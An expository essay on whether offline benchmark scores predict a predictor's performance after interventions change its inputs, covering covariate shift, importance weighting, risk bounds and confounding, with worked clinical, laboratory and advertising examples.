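# Whether offline benchmark scores predict deployment performance after inputs are changed by intervention

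## What a recorded score measures and what an intervention changes

A benchmark score measures how well a predictor does on previously recorded data. A predictor here is any fitted rule f that maps an input x to a forecast of an outcome y, such as a clinical model that turns a patient's chart into a probability of infection, or a recommender that turns a viewing history into a guess at the next click. Developers compute the score offline, before release, and then they, their customers, or a regulator use it to guess how the predictor will do in use. The guess is fairly safe if inputs keep arriving the way they used to, but often something changes them. For example, a hospital changes which tests its doctors order, or applicants learn which answers get a loan. How well the old score still predicts performance then depends on what changed the inputs, and how.

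*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the spread of scoring models on unseen data to the late 1980s, when the US defence research agency DARPA adopted the Common Task Framework. Researchers built their models with public data, and DARPA judged the results on data the researchers had not seen.

### What the score estimates

Scoring starts with a loss, a number ℓ(f(x), y) that grows as the forecast gets worse. For a forecast probability a common choice is squared error, (y − f(x))², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The risk of a predictor is its expected loss under a stated distribution. Write P for the historical distribution, which produced the training and test data, and Q for the deployed distribution, which the predictor meets in use. Then

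R_P(f) = E_P[ℓ(f(x), y)] and R_Q(f) = E_Q[ℓ(f(x), y)].

Nobody knows P, so developers can't compute R_P(f) exactly and instead estimate it with a held-out test. They set aside some recorded cases, fit the predictor without them, and average its losses on them. This average is the historical score. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for treating it as an estimate of R_P(f): the test cases must be independent of the predictor, they must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them.

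If losses lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality puts the average loss on 10,000 test cases within about 0.014 of the true risk, with 95% probability. Scores from small test sets are less precise. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, 160 submitted models predicted how 15-year-olds were doing, using a survey of about 4,200 families. When the organisers resampled the test data, the winning model for school grades changed more than half the time, even though there had been no intervention.

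Excess risk is a predictor's risk minus the lowest risk that any predictor in the comparison class has under the same distribution. It measures how much of the risk is due to the predictor rather than the difficulty of the problem. For example, a forecast of 50% for a fair coin has a squared error of 0.25 on every toss but an excess risk of zero.

More test cases from P shrink the sampling error in R_P(f) but give the developer no information about Q. Cross-validation, which rotates the held-out portion through the data, has the same limit. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021) point out in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* that it assumes training and test data come from the same distribution.

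### Seeing an input and setting it

P and Q can differ for dull reasons, such as an older population or a new town. An intervention is something more specific: an action that replaces or alters the process producing the inputs, as opposed to a change in which inputs happen to turn up. Describing one takes a structural causal model. This is a list of assignments, one for each variable, and each assignment computes its variable from that variable's direct causes plus some noise. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, work with a model that in simplified form reads

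H := noise
X := h(H, noise)
Y := g(X, H, noise)

where H stands for whatever nobody recorded. To intervene is to swap one or more of these lines and leave the others alone. The edited list then generates the deployed distribution.

In a hypothetical clinic with 1,000 patients, 200 recently had contact with an infectious person. Half of those 200 caught the infection, compared with 5% of the other 800. The doctors ask about contact and order a blood test for exactly the patients who report it. The records include the test order (x = 1 or x = 0) but not contact. Contact is therefore an unrecorded confounder, a cause of both the input and the outcome. A predictor fitted to these records to estimate infection risk before test results come back outputs 50% for patients with a test order and 5% for the rest, which are the best possible forecasts from the test order alone.

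The clinic now starts choosing whom to test by coin toss. Ordering a blood test doesn't change who is infected, so the infection rate among tested patients drops to the overall rate of 14% (100 plus 40 patients out of 1,000). In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, P(y = 1 | x = 1) is the chance of infection on *seeing* that a patient has a test order, which is 50% here, and P(y = 1 | do(x = 1)) is the chance after somebody *sets* the order, which is 14%.

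*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) gives two less clinical examples. The frequency of storks predicts human birth rates in Europe reasonably well, but adding storks would not produce more babies. In the second example, a web shop recommends a laptop to a customer who is looking for a laptop rucksack. The two purchases are equally informative about each other in the sales records, but people want the rucksack because they own a laptop. The recommendation is an intervention, and the sales records were collected without it.

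Interventions differ in how much they preserve of the process that used to set the input. Eberhardt and Scheines, in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, describe a continuum from "hard" to "soft" interventions. A hard intervention alone determines the input, either by fixing its value or by drawing it at random, so the input no longer depends on its usual causes. A randomised drug trial does this to treatment. A soft intervention changes how the input responds to its causes without removing their influence. Their example is adding $10,000 a year to people's incomes. Income still depends on education and family background, so any correlation between income and health that those causes produce remains. In the clinic, a soft intervention would keep testing everyone who reports contact and use a coin toss to decide whether to test each of the other 800. About 600 patients would then be tested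 and 120 of them, or 20%, would have the infection, so a test order would keep some of its old value as a sign of infection.

Interventions have several sources. An outside policy may set the inputs, as in the clinic. Users may select inputs based on the predictor's own output, as when a laboratory synthesises only the molecules with the highest predicted activity. People may change their inputs once they learn how the predictor treats them. A high predicted risk may trigger treatment, which changes the outcome the predictor forecast. Outputs may affect later inputs, as when a driving system's steering determines what its camera records next. Developers may also alter the system around the predictor, for example by giving a language model new tools or a new filter.

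### Splitting the change in two

Let r_P(x) be the predictor's expected loss at input x before the intervention, and r_Q(x) its expected loss at the same input afterwards. Averaging r_P over the historical inputs gives R_P, and averaging r_Q over the deployed inputs gives R_Q, so

R_Q − R_P = E_Q[r_Q(x)] − E_P[r_P(x)].

Add and subtract E_Q[r_P(x)], which is the old loss at each input averaged over the new inputs, and the change splits:

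R_Q − R_P = [E_Q r_P(x) − E_P r_P(x)] + E_Q[r_Q(x) − r_P(x)].

The first part comes from a change in the mix of inputs, such as more or fewer hard cases, and the second from a change in the relation between input and outcome. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses this identity to diagnose predictors that have got worse, and calls the parts covariate shift and outcome shift.

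Both effects occur in the clinic example. Under the old practice, the squared error averages 0.25 for tested patients and 0.0475 for the rest, which gives R_P = 0.0880. The coin toss raises the tested share from 20% to 50%. The average error for tested patients stays at 0.25, because a forecast of 50% has a squared error of 0.25 whatever the outcome. For untested patients it rises to 0.1285, because 14% of them now have an infection, while the predictor still forecasts 5%. This gives R_Q = 0.1893. Of the increase of 0.1013, the new mix of patients accounts for 0.0608 and the changed relation for 0.0405.

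Excess risk gives a different breakdown of the same increase. After the policy change, the best available forecast is 14% for everybody, with a risk of 0.1204. The old predictor's excess risk has therefore risen from zero to 0.0689. No predictor could have avoided the other 0.0324 of the increase, because the test order no longer carries information about contact.

Covariate shift, strictly defined, changes the distribution of inputs but not the distribution of outcomes given each input. Then r_Q equals r_P at every input and the second part is zero. An intervention on x meets this condition if no hidden variable drives both x and y, because setting x to a value then gives the same distribution of y as observing that value. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* therefore overstates the case when it says that a statistical model's predictions are accurate only under identical experimental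 conditions. If x and y do have a hidden common cause, the condition generally fails. Christiansen and colleagues note that an intervention on X leaves the distribution of Y given both X and H unchanged but may change the distribution of Y given X alone, and the predictor receives only X.

At the opposite extreme, the mix of inputs stays the same and the relation between inputs and outcome changes. *Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning* (Vankadara, Rendsburg and colleagues, 2022) defines a "statistical risk", where y follows from observing x, and a "causal risk", where y follows from setting x. The paper draws x from the same distribution in both, so the first part of the gap is zero by construction and hidden causes account for the whole gap. Suppose the clinic used a weighted coin to choose which patients to test, at the same 20% rate as the doctors. Anyone monitoring the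 inputs would find nothing unusual, but the risk would still rise from 0.0880 to 0.1528.

The identity needs some care in use. For one thing, r_P(x) has no meaning at inputs that never occurred under P. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by comparing losses only on a shared distribution S, which gives most weight to inputs common in both settings (its density is proportional to pq/(p + q), where p and q are the two input densities). The change then has three parts:

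R_Q − R_P = [E_S r_P − E_P r_P] + E_S[r_Q − r_P] + [E_Q r_Q − E_S r_Q].

Their running example is a predictor of employment that has 70% accuracy in West Virginia, where its data came from, and 61% in Maryland. If the first part accounts for most of the drop, Maryland has more of the people who were already hard to classify in West Virginia, and reweighting the old data may help. A large second part means that similar people have different chances of having a job in the two states, which calls for new labels or new variables. A large third part points to kinds of people who were rare or absent in the old data, so somebody has to survey them, and reweighting cannot replace that. Subbaswamy and colleagues make the same point about hospitals. Emergency department records cannot show how a model will perform in intensive care, where things happen that never happen in an emergency department.

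The split also depends on the order of the steps. Changing the relation first and the mix second splits the clinic's drop into 0.0648 for the relation and 0.0365 for the mix, with the same total. A claim like "60% of the drop is covariate shift" therefore reflects the order chosen as well as what changed at the clinic.

The total change in performance can be small even when its two parts are large, because they can have opposite signs and cancel. It can also be small when the damage is large but falls on only a few people. Singh and colleagues imagine a readmission model with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another. Accuracy could still have collapsed for one group of patients, so they test for subgroups in which either part exceeds a tolerance that a domain expert sets in advance.

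### Level, order and decisions

People use a historical score to judge at least three things: what a predictor's error rate will be after release, which of two predictors will do better, and whether actions based on the forecasts will turn out well. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat usefulness separately from error and rank, and attach extra conditions to it. The metric has to reflect what the decision-maker gains and loses, and the benchmark task has to match the application.

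The answers can come apart even in the clinic. Give the predictor a lazy rival that outputs 14% for every patient.

| Predictor | Recorded risk | Risk after coin-toss testing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% if tested, 5% if not | 0.0880 | 0.1893 |
| 14% for everyone | 0.1204 | 0.1204 |

The lazy predictor's recorded score exactly matches its risk after release. The other predictor's risk more than doubles, so the recorded scores rank the two predictors in the wrong order for deployment.

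In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, the best-known image classification benchmark, by following the original collection procedure. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that models did about 11 to 14% worse on the new images but their ranking stayed the same. This is decent evidence that a ranking can hold under a mild change even when scores fall, but weak evidence about interventions, because Recht's team was trying to repeat the original process rather than replace it.

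Decisions need a separate check even when nothing shifts. Suppose the clinic keeps its old testing practice, so that level and order both hold, and a drug is worth giving only above a 60% chance of infection. Neither predictor's estimates ever reach 60%, so the clinic treats nobody with either one, and the better score makes no difference. With a milder drug, worth giving above 20%, the clinic would use the first predictor to treat the 200 tested patients and reach 100 of the 140 infections, but with the lazy predictor it would still treat nobody. After the switch to coin tosses, the clinic would use the first predictor to treat about 500 patients and reach about 70 infections, the same as if it had picked those patients at random.

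GraphCast, a neural network for weather forecasting from 2023, was the first machine-learning model to beat the leading operational physics-based forecast on several key metrics of WeatherBench, the field's main benchmark. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that this did not settle whether to deploy it. Its longer-range forecasts tend to be too smooth, the default metrics penalise missed storms too lightly, and the model doesn't estimate its own uncertainty, which people planning an energy supply need. They suggest that such planners write their own metric that penalises overestimating sunshine more than underestimating it.

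## When only the mix of inputs changes

Interventions are easiest to plan for when they cause only covariate shift. The losses on the old test cases are still right, but the cases are in the wrong proportions, which reweighting can correct.

Suppose a laboratory uses a predictor to guess, from the sequence of a peptide (a chain of amino acids), whether it will dissolve in water. Long peptides used to be expensive, so 90% of the recorded ones are short. The predictor is wrong about 5% of the short peptides and 30% of the long ones, so its historical error rate is 7.5%. The laboratory then buys its own synthesiser, after which 60% of its peptides are long. Whether a peptide dissolves depends on its chemistry, not its price, so price is not a confounder. As long as the laboratory selects sequences within each length as it did before, the two error rates stay the same. The overall error rate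 rises to 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30% = 20%, which the laboratory could have calculated before buying the synthesiser.

### Reweighting the record

The expected losses r_P(x) and r_Q(x) are now equal, so call both r(x), and let p(x) and q(x) be how common x is under P and Q. Then

R_Q(f) = Σ q(x) r(x) = Σ p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · r(x) = E_P[w(x) ℓ(f(x), y)],

where w(x) = q(x)/p(x) is the density ratio, the number of times more common x is in deployment than in the record. Averaging old losses with these weights is called importance weighting.

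| Peptides | Share before | Share after | Weight | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 90% | 40% | 0.44 | 5% |
| Long | 10% | 60% | 6 | 30% |

Real inputs come in more than two kinds, and usually nobody knows the ratio. A common way to estimate it is to train a classifier to tell recorded inputs from new ones. With equal numbers of both, the classifier's odds that x is new estimate w(x). This requires a sample of new inputs but not their outcomes. An intervention can be easier to handle than natural drift because whoever sets the inputs may know the new mix exactly, as the laboratory does. A system that logs how likely it was to take each action has a similar advantage. There is less theory for cases where the ratio is only an estimate. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much of the existing work assumes the ratio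 is bounded or known exactly.

### Two bounds

Suppose the laboratory knows only its historical score, and that no kind of peptide will become more than B times as common. If losses can't be negative, replacing every weight with B gives

R_Q(f) = E_P[w(x) r(x)] ≤ B · E_P[r(x)] = B · R_P(f).

With B = 6, the bound is 45%, which is valid but not very useful when the actual deployed error rate is 20%. The bound is exact only if all the errors fall on inputs whose ratio equals B. A predictor that was never wrong about short peptides would have a score of 3% and a deployed error rate of 18%, six times as high.

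A second bound uses the spread of the weights instead of the largest one. The weights average 1 under P, so

R_Q − R_P = E_P[(w − 1) r] = E_P[(w − 1)(r − R_P)].

This is the covariance of the weight and the risk. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

|R_Q − R_P| ≤ sqrt(E_P[(w − 1)²] · Var_P(r)) = sqrt(χ²(Q‖P) · Var_P(r)),

where χ²(Q‖P) = E_P[w²] − 1 is the chi-square divergence. For the peptides χ² is 2.78 and the variance of r is 0.0056, so the bound is 12.5 points. That is exactly the gap between 7.5% and 20%. The bound is exact because, with only two kinds of input, the weight is always a linear function of the risk.

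With more kinds of input, the bound is usually too pessimistic. Suppose the synthesiser left the lengths alone and raised the share of peptides with some chemical tag from 10% to 60%. The tag is equally common among short and long peptides and doesn't affect the predictor. Both χ² and the variance are the same as before, so the bound still allows a change of 12.5 points, but the error rate doesn't change. The change in error rate depends on whether the inputs that become common are the ones the predictor gets wrong, and neither B nor χ² contains that information.

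The two bounds can also disagree about whether there is a problem in the first place. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, give the example of recorded inputs from a normal distribution with variance 0.9 and deployed inputs from one with variance 1. The ratio grows without limit in the tails, so no finite B exists. But hardly any inputs lie out there, and χ² works out at about 0.006. (If the recorded variance were 0.5 or less, χ² would be infinite too.)

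### What the test set is worth afterwards

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. The usual measure is the effective sample size, n / E_P[w²], which equals n / (1 + χ²). The laboratory's 1,000 test cases have an effective sample size of about 265, because the roughly 100 long peptides among them now account for 60% of the weight.

This rule of thumb is exact when losses are equally noisy at every input. Losses on long peptides are noisier, so the true figure here is closer to 200. The reweighted error rate of 20% has a standard error of about 2.8 points, compared with 1.3 points for 1,000 fresh cases from the new mix.

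*Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Maia Polo and Vicente, 2020) reports that importance weighting is commonly thought to fail because of small effective sample sizes, and that earlier researchers argued this happens more often with many features. For example, if 30 independent yes/no features each move from a 50/50 split to 70/30, each multiplies E_P[w²] by only 1.16, but together they multiply it by about 86. The effective sample size of 1,000 test cases is then about 12, and the largest ratio is about 24,000.

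### Excess risk needs a shared truth

For squared loss, the best possible forecast at x is the true regression function f*(x) = E[y | x]. A predictor's risk is its average squared distance from f* plus noise that no predictor can remove. The first bound carries over to this distance:

E_Q[(f − f*)²] = E_P[w (f − f*)²] ≤ B · E_P[(f − f*)²].

Suppose 95% of short peptides and 30% of long ones dissolve. A predictor that predicts 90% for short peptides and 45% for long ones has an excess risk of 0.0045 under the old mix and 0.0145 under the new one, which is within the bound of 0.027.

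The same f* appears on both sides of the bound, so the bound fails if the intervention changes f*. This happened at the clinic that switched to testing by coin toss. Its predictor had zero excess risk on the records and no density ratio was above 2.5, so the bound on excess risk after the switch would be zero, but the excess risk rose to 0.0689. A larger B would not help, because B is multiplied by the excess risk on the records, which is zero.

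### When the model cannot fit the truth

There is another catch even if f* stays the same. The developer may be choosing from a class of predictors that doesn't contain it.

Suppose the laboratory's model outputs the same probability for every peptide. The best single number is 88.5% under the old mix and 56% under the new one. More recorded data only brings the fit closer to 88.5%. At 88.5%, the model's excess risk over the best single-number model is zero under the old mix and 0.106 under the new one, although the chemistry hasn't changed and the ratio is still at most 6. If the laboratory fits the same model with weights of 0.44 and 6, it gets 56%.

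*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) shows when such weights are worth using. The density ratio is the best weight in large samples if the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation, but equal weights are best if the model is correctly specified. At moderate sample sizes, the best choice lies between the two, and Shimodaira selects it with an information criterion, an estimate of the expected loss.

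Tian (2024) argues in *Lecture 3* that when a model is correctly specified, the true parameters maximize the expected log-likelihood at every input, and so under every mix of inputs. At any input x, their expected log-likelihood exceeds that of any other parameters by a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. A model with separate numbers for short and long peptides would therefore settle on 95% and 30% whatever mix of the two the laboratory ordered.

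### How much data a new mix costs

Shimodaira's results are about very large samples, and his proof that equal weights are best compared only different weightings. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extended it to finite samples and to all methods. They proved that, with a correctly specified parametric model and enough data, no method that learns from the recorded outcomes beats plain maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The excess risk is of the order

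Tr(I_Q I_P⁻¹) / n,

where I_P and I_Q are the Fisher information matrices under the two distributions. The inverse of I_P describes how uncertain the parameters are after fitting, and I_Q describes how much errors in them cost in deployment.

The result needs no bound on the density ratio. In linear regression on ten standard normal inputs, an intervention that shifts one input by three standard deviations raises the trace from 10 to 19, so the excess risk roughly doubles. But E_P[w²] is e⁹, or about 8,100, so a reweighted test set of 1,000 cases has an effective size of about an eighth of one case. The predictor may work well in its new setting, but the old test set can't be used to confirm this, so the developer has to trust that the relation is linear.

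Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are expressive enough to be approximately well specified. That may be right, but it isn't enough to show that their theorem applies to these models, because the proof also relies on regularity conditions and a sample size that can grow quickly with the number of parameters. They also show that under misspecification, plain maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong answer in cases where the weighted version does not, though their guarantee for the weighted version requires a bounded ratio.

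The answer changes for more flexible models. Ma and colleagues study kernel methods, which fit functions from a rich class while limiting their roughness. For a kernel of rank D (linear regression on D features is one example) and noise variance σ², the best worst-case excess risk is of the order σ²BD/n. With a ratio bound of 6, the laboratory may therefore need up to six times as much data. This is a worst case over all pairs of distributions with the same B, so it is consistent with the milder figure for a particular shift.

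Kernel ridge regression, which adds a penalty for roughness, gets within a logarithmic factor of this rate without any weights. It needs B only to set the penalty. Unpenalised least squares over a fixed set of functions, which is optimal when nothing shifts, can fail badly here. It finds the function closest to the truth on the recorded inputs, and this function can be far off on the deployed ones. Ma and colleagues construct problems with B growing like n^(2/3) in which the worst-case error of least squares never goes to zero, while that of ridge regression shrinks like n^(−2/9).

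Weights become useful again when the ratio is unbounded but E_P[w²] is at most some V². *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, by Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, points out simple cases in which importance weighting fails, then gives guarantees under this condition. Ma and colleagues capped the weights at sqrt(nV²), which improved the rate for kernels of rank D from sqrt(V²D/n) to V²D/n, up to logarithmic factors. Here n/V² is again the effective sample size. With 1,000 peptides the cap would be about 61, so it wouldn't affect the laboratory's weights.

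The error can be bounded even when V² is infinite. *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (Zamolodtchikov, 2026) replaces the ratio with E_Q[p(x)^(−γ)], which is large when many deployed inputs fall where there is little recorded data. The largest γ that keeps this finite limits how fast the excess risk can fall. For example, if the recorded density falls off like x⁻³ and the deployed density like x⁻², both B and χ² are infinite. For a function of one variable with bounded slope, the error bound still shrinks, but at roughly n^(−1/3) rather than the usual n^(−2/3), so halving it takes about eight times as much data instead of about three times.

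### Tightening the worst case

The 45% bound uses only the average score. A laboratory that also knows its error rates by length can get a tighter bound without knowing the new mix. Gui, Barber and Ma (2024), in *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint*, look for the weights within given limits that make R_Q as large as possible. These weights give the riskiest inputs the highest weight allowed and take it away from the safest. If no kind of peptide can become more than six times as common, long ones can make up at most 60% of the new mix, so the worst-case error rate is 20%.

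Gui and colleagues' main idea is to constrain the shape of the weights. People can often rank inputs by how much more common they will become, even if they don't know the amounts. The weights must then rise along that ranking, which is called the isotonic constraint. Gui and colleagues prove that the worst case under this constraint equals the worst case without it, once averaging has smoothed out any fall in risk along the ranking.

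Suppose the laboratory had instead expected short peptides to become relatively more common. Ranked from long to short, the error rates fall from 30% to 5%, so averaging replaces both with 7.5%, and the worst-case increase is zero. If long peptides become relatively more common, the error rates already rise along the ranking, so the constraint doesn't help and the worst case is still 20%.

Gui and colleagues tested the method on Portuguese wines, using 4,898 white wines as the record and 1,599 red wines as the deployment. The task was to predict, from chemical measurements, an interval that would contain a wine's quality rating 90% of the time. Intervals tuned on white wines contained the true rating for fewer than 90% of red wines. Reweighting didn't fix this because the ratio was estimated from only 50 wines of each colour. A standard worst-case method made the intervals extremely wide.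 Adding the shape constraint, which ranked wines by the same rough ratio, brought coverage to the target without much extra width.

This result is encouraging, but wine colour is not an intervention. To check that the ranking was roughly right, the team also used a density estimate fitted to all the wines of both colours, which a developer wouldn't have before release.

We can also tighten the worst case by specifying which part of the process the intervention can change. Subbaswamy and colleagues search a clinical test set for the subsample with the highest average loss, while holding chosen variables fixed. Keeping 60% of the cases corresponds to B = 1/0.6, or about 1.67. When they let all the inputs shift, the worst subsample had a very different age distribution from the full data, but the distribution did not change when they let only test ordering vary, given what the doctors knew about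 each patient. The second result describes a change in testing policy only if the recorded patient information covers the confounders. The coin-toss clinic would not meet this condition because it never recorded contact.

### Inputs that never occurred

If the laboratory starts making ring-shaped peptides and the record contains none, then p(x) is zero for those peptides and q(x) is not, so the ratio is infinite and neither bound applies. *Engression* (2023), a paper on extrapolation in regression, notes that assuming a bounded ratio rules this situation out. If rings make up 10% of the new peptides and the rest keep their 40/60 mix, the error rate will be 20% on nine tenths of the peptides and could be anything from 0% to 100% on the others. We can conclude from the record only that the overall error rate will be between 18% and 28%.

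A reweighted score can hide the fact that some deployment inputs are missing from the record. If a tenth are missing, the true weights would average 0.9 over the record instead of 1, but fitted weights may not show this shortfall. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026) warns that the usual least-squares fit still runs without trouble outside the range of the data, but its output there is extrapolation rather than estimation. The survey compares this to a problem in logistic regression, where an input that separates the classes perfectly, or nearly so, drives the fitted coefficient towards infinity.

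Offline and deployment performance can also differ when every individual input value appears in the benchmark. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) considers records from experiments that varied one input at a time, followed by a deployment that combines the inputs. If the laboratory has tested heat and salt only separately, the formulas a·heat + b·salt and a·heat + b·salt + c·heat·salt agree on every recorded case, whatever c is. They therefore get the same score on those records, but their predictions can differ by any amount when heat and salt are combined.

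Predicting further than this requires an assumption about how the relation continues. *Engression* and *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* both use the whole distribution of outcomes rather than just the average, because if noise disturbs the input before the function acts on it, outcomes recorded near the edge of the data already reflect the function slightly beyond that edge. *Progression* (2024) instead uses extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large values, and acknowledges that no method is best in all applications. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) derives upper and lower bounds outside the data from an explicit extrapolation assumption.

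In a crude version for the peptides, the longest recorded ones have 40 amino acids and an error rate of 30%, and a chemist assumes that each extra amino acid adds at most one percentage point. The error rate at 50 amino acids is then at most 40%. The records can't confirm the one-point limit beyond 40 amino acids, so the laboratory has to justify it from chemistry or make and test some longer peptides.

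## When hidden causes shape both the inputs and the outcome

The laboratory could reweight its old test results because a peptide's chance of dissolving didn't depend on why the laboratory had made it. When something unrecorded influences both the input and the outcome, the chance of an outcome does depend on why the input has its value. A regression can then predict outcomes accurately for inputs that people only observe, but fail when somebody sets the inputs to those same values.

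Suppose a shop advertises more in weeks when demand is high anyway. Let x be advertising, y sales and z seasonal demand, each as a difference from its average. The shop sets x = z, and sales follow

y = x + z + ε,

where z and the noise ε are independent and have variance 1. Nobody records z. It equals x in every recorded week, so a regression on the records finds y = 2x + ε. Half of that slope comes from advertising and half from demand.

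The shop then sets its advertising at random, with the same average and spread as before. An extra unit of advertising still adds one unit of sales, but it no longer coincides with an extra unit of demand.

| Predictor | Historical score (squared error) | Risk after the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1 | 3 |
| x | 2 | 2 |
| 0 every week | 5 | 3 |

After the intervention, the model that predicts best on the recorded data predicts worse than the causal model, and no better than a model that ignores advertising. Reweighting the recorded data can't fix this, because each level of advertising is as common after the intervention as it was before.

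### Where the extra risk comes from

Vankadara and colleagues study the same problem with many inputs and many hidden causes. Their model is y = xᵀβ + zᵀα + ε, where x is a linear mixture of the hidden causes z. The vector β holds the true effects of the inputs. The best guess of the hidden contribution zᵀα from x is xᵀΓ, for some vector Γ, and the rest of it is noise as far as x is concerned. On the record, then,

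y = xᵀ(β + Γ) + noise of variance σ².

Somebody now sets x, drawing it from its old distribution but independently of z. The hidden contribution is still there, but x carries no information about it, so all of it counts as noise:

y = xᵀβ + noise of variance σ² + ‖Γ‖².

Here ‖v‖² means vᵀΣv, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, so ‖Γ‖² is the variance of xᵀΓ. (The paper's text subtracts ‖Γ‖² at this step by mistake, but its Proposition 1 has the right sign.) For a linear predictor with coefficients b, the two risks are

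R_P(b) = ‖b − (β + Γ)‖² + σ²

R_Q(b) = ‖b − β‖² + σ² + ‖Γ‖².

The historical optimum is b = β + Γ. Its score is σ², but its risk after the intervention is σ² + 2‖Γ‖². Half of the increase, ‖Γ‖², is unavoidable. The causal predictor b = β would have avoided the other half, which *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (2025) calls the causal excess risk.

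Subtracting one formula from the other gives the gap for any linear predictor:

R_Q(b) − R_P(b) = 2(b − β)ᵀΣΓ.

The causal predictor has a gap of zero, so its score of 2 in the shop is accurate, even though it is the worse score. The gap can also be negative. For example, predicting zero every week scores 5 on the record but has a risk of 3 afterwards.

The ranking can reverse because the predictor with slope closer to β + Γ scores better on the record, while the one with slope closer to β scores better under intervention. In the shop, two slopes swap ranks exactly when their midpoint lies between 1 and 2. Slopes of 5 and 3, whose midpoint is 4, would have kept their order.

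### Why the record can't settle it

The shop could not learn how much of the slope is due to advertising by collecting more weeks of the same kind of data, because the equation y = βx + (2 − β)z + ε produces the same records for every value of β as long as x = z. The historical score of the predictor 2x is therefore 1 for every β. Here Γ = 2 − β, so the predictor's risk after the intervention is 1 + 2Γ², which is 1 if advertising explains the whole slope and grows without limit as β moves away from 2.

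*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) proves a general lower limit on interventional risk for models with yes/no variables. The limit applies to every method that learns only from observational data, however much data it has. Held-out tests can't detect the remaining risk because the competing models behave identically on all observational data.

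Bounding the gap therefore requires an assumption about the hidden causes, data collected under a different process, or knowledge of how often people took each action in the past.

### Shrinking the coefficients

*Causal Regularization* (Janzing, 2019) starts from an analogy between confounding and overfitting. In a small data set, noise correlates with the inputs by chance and pulls the fitted coefficients away from their true values. A hidden cause also makes the noise correlate with the inputs, but this correlation doesn't go away with more data. Janzing constructs a model, with randomly chosen links from hidden sources to the inputs and outcome, in which the coefficient errors from overfitting and confounding have exactly the same distribution. In this model, fitting unlimited data with 50 hidden sources is like fitting 50 cases with no confounding.

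The usual remedy for overfitting is a penalty on large coefficients, so Janzing proposes keeping the penalty even with unlimited data. Ridge regression minimises the squared error plus λ times the squared length of b. In the shop this gives

b = 2/(1 + λ).

A penalty of λ = 1 recovers the true effect exactly. But the shop can't find that value by cross-validation, because the held-out weeks come from P, like the training weeks, and with enough data, λ = 0 predicts them best. Cross-validation for the causal problem would need data in which the hidden sources act on the inputs and outcome differently.

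Janzing instead estimates the strength of the confounding and uses it to choose the ridge penalty λ. The estimate assumes that confounding tends to push the coefficients towards combinations of inputs that vary little. In simulations with 1,000 cases, 30 inputs and hidden causes, ridge regression with this penalty clearly beat both the unpenalised fit and all-zero coefficients in 69% of runs, and did clearly worse than at least one of them in 8%. With a cross-validated penalty, it clearly beat both in 8% of runs and did clearly worse than at least one in 56%. In other simulations with 50 cases and no hidden causes, the two penalties succeeded about equally often.

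In one test on real data, the inputs were pixels from a webcam image, the outcome was the reading of a light sensor, and LEDs were a hidden cause of both. The method clearly improved three of the nine cases where improvement was possible and made none worse. In another test, Janzing hid the alcohol content of red wines from a regression of taste on ingredients. With ridge regression, the relative squared error of the remaining coefficients fell from about 0.8 to 0.45. This error was measured against the coefficients from a regression that included alcohol, which are plausibly correct but haven't been confirmed by experiment.

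I think these results support using some extra penalty more than they support any particular value of it. *A Consistent Estimator for Confounding Strength* (Rendsburg, Vankadara and colleagues, 2022) shows that the estimator Janzing used generally doesn't converge to the right answer as data accumulate. The paper derives one that does, but it still assumes that the causal mechanisms are independent of each other. Janzing also asks readers not to repeat the claim about shrinkage without stating its strong assumptions.

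### How strong is the confounding?

How much to shrink depends on a single number, which Vankadara and colleagues call the confounding strength. For uncorrelated inputs with variance 1, it is

ζ = Γᵀ(β + Γ) / ‖β + Γ‖².

This is the share of the historical signal that comes from hidden causes, and it can be negative or greater than 1. With unlimited data, ridge regression multiplies the historical coefficients by 1/(1 + λ). The multiple of them closest to β is 1 − ζ, so the best penalty is λ = ζ/(1 − ζ) as long as ζ is below 1. Every row of this table fits the shop's records equally well:

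| True effect of advertising | Γ | ζ | Risk of 2x after the intervention | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | −0.5 | 3 | −1/3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 9 | infinite |
| −1 | 3 | 1.5 | 19 | infinite |

In the first row, the hidden cause masks part of the effect, so shrinking the fitted slope makes predictions worse and the best penalty is negative. In the last two rows, the slope is useless or has the wrong sign, and the shop should ignore it.

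With limited data, models can also overfit in the ordinary way. Vankadara and colleagues study the case where the number of inputs grows in proportion to the number of cases. They prove that the best penalty for the intervention rises with ζ, and is larger than the best penalty for the historical score exactly when ζ is positive. A model that fits its training data perfectly can sometimes have the lowest possible historical risk, but it cannot have the lowest possible risk after an intervention if ζ is positive. When ζ is above 0.5, the perfectly fitting model with the smallest coefficients does worse than predicting zero.

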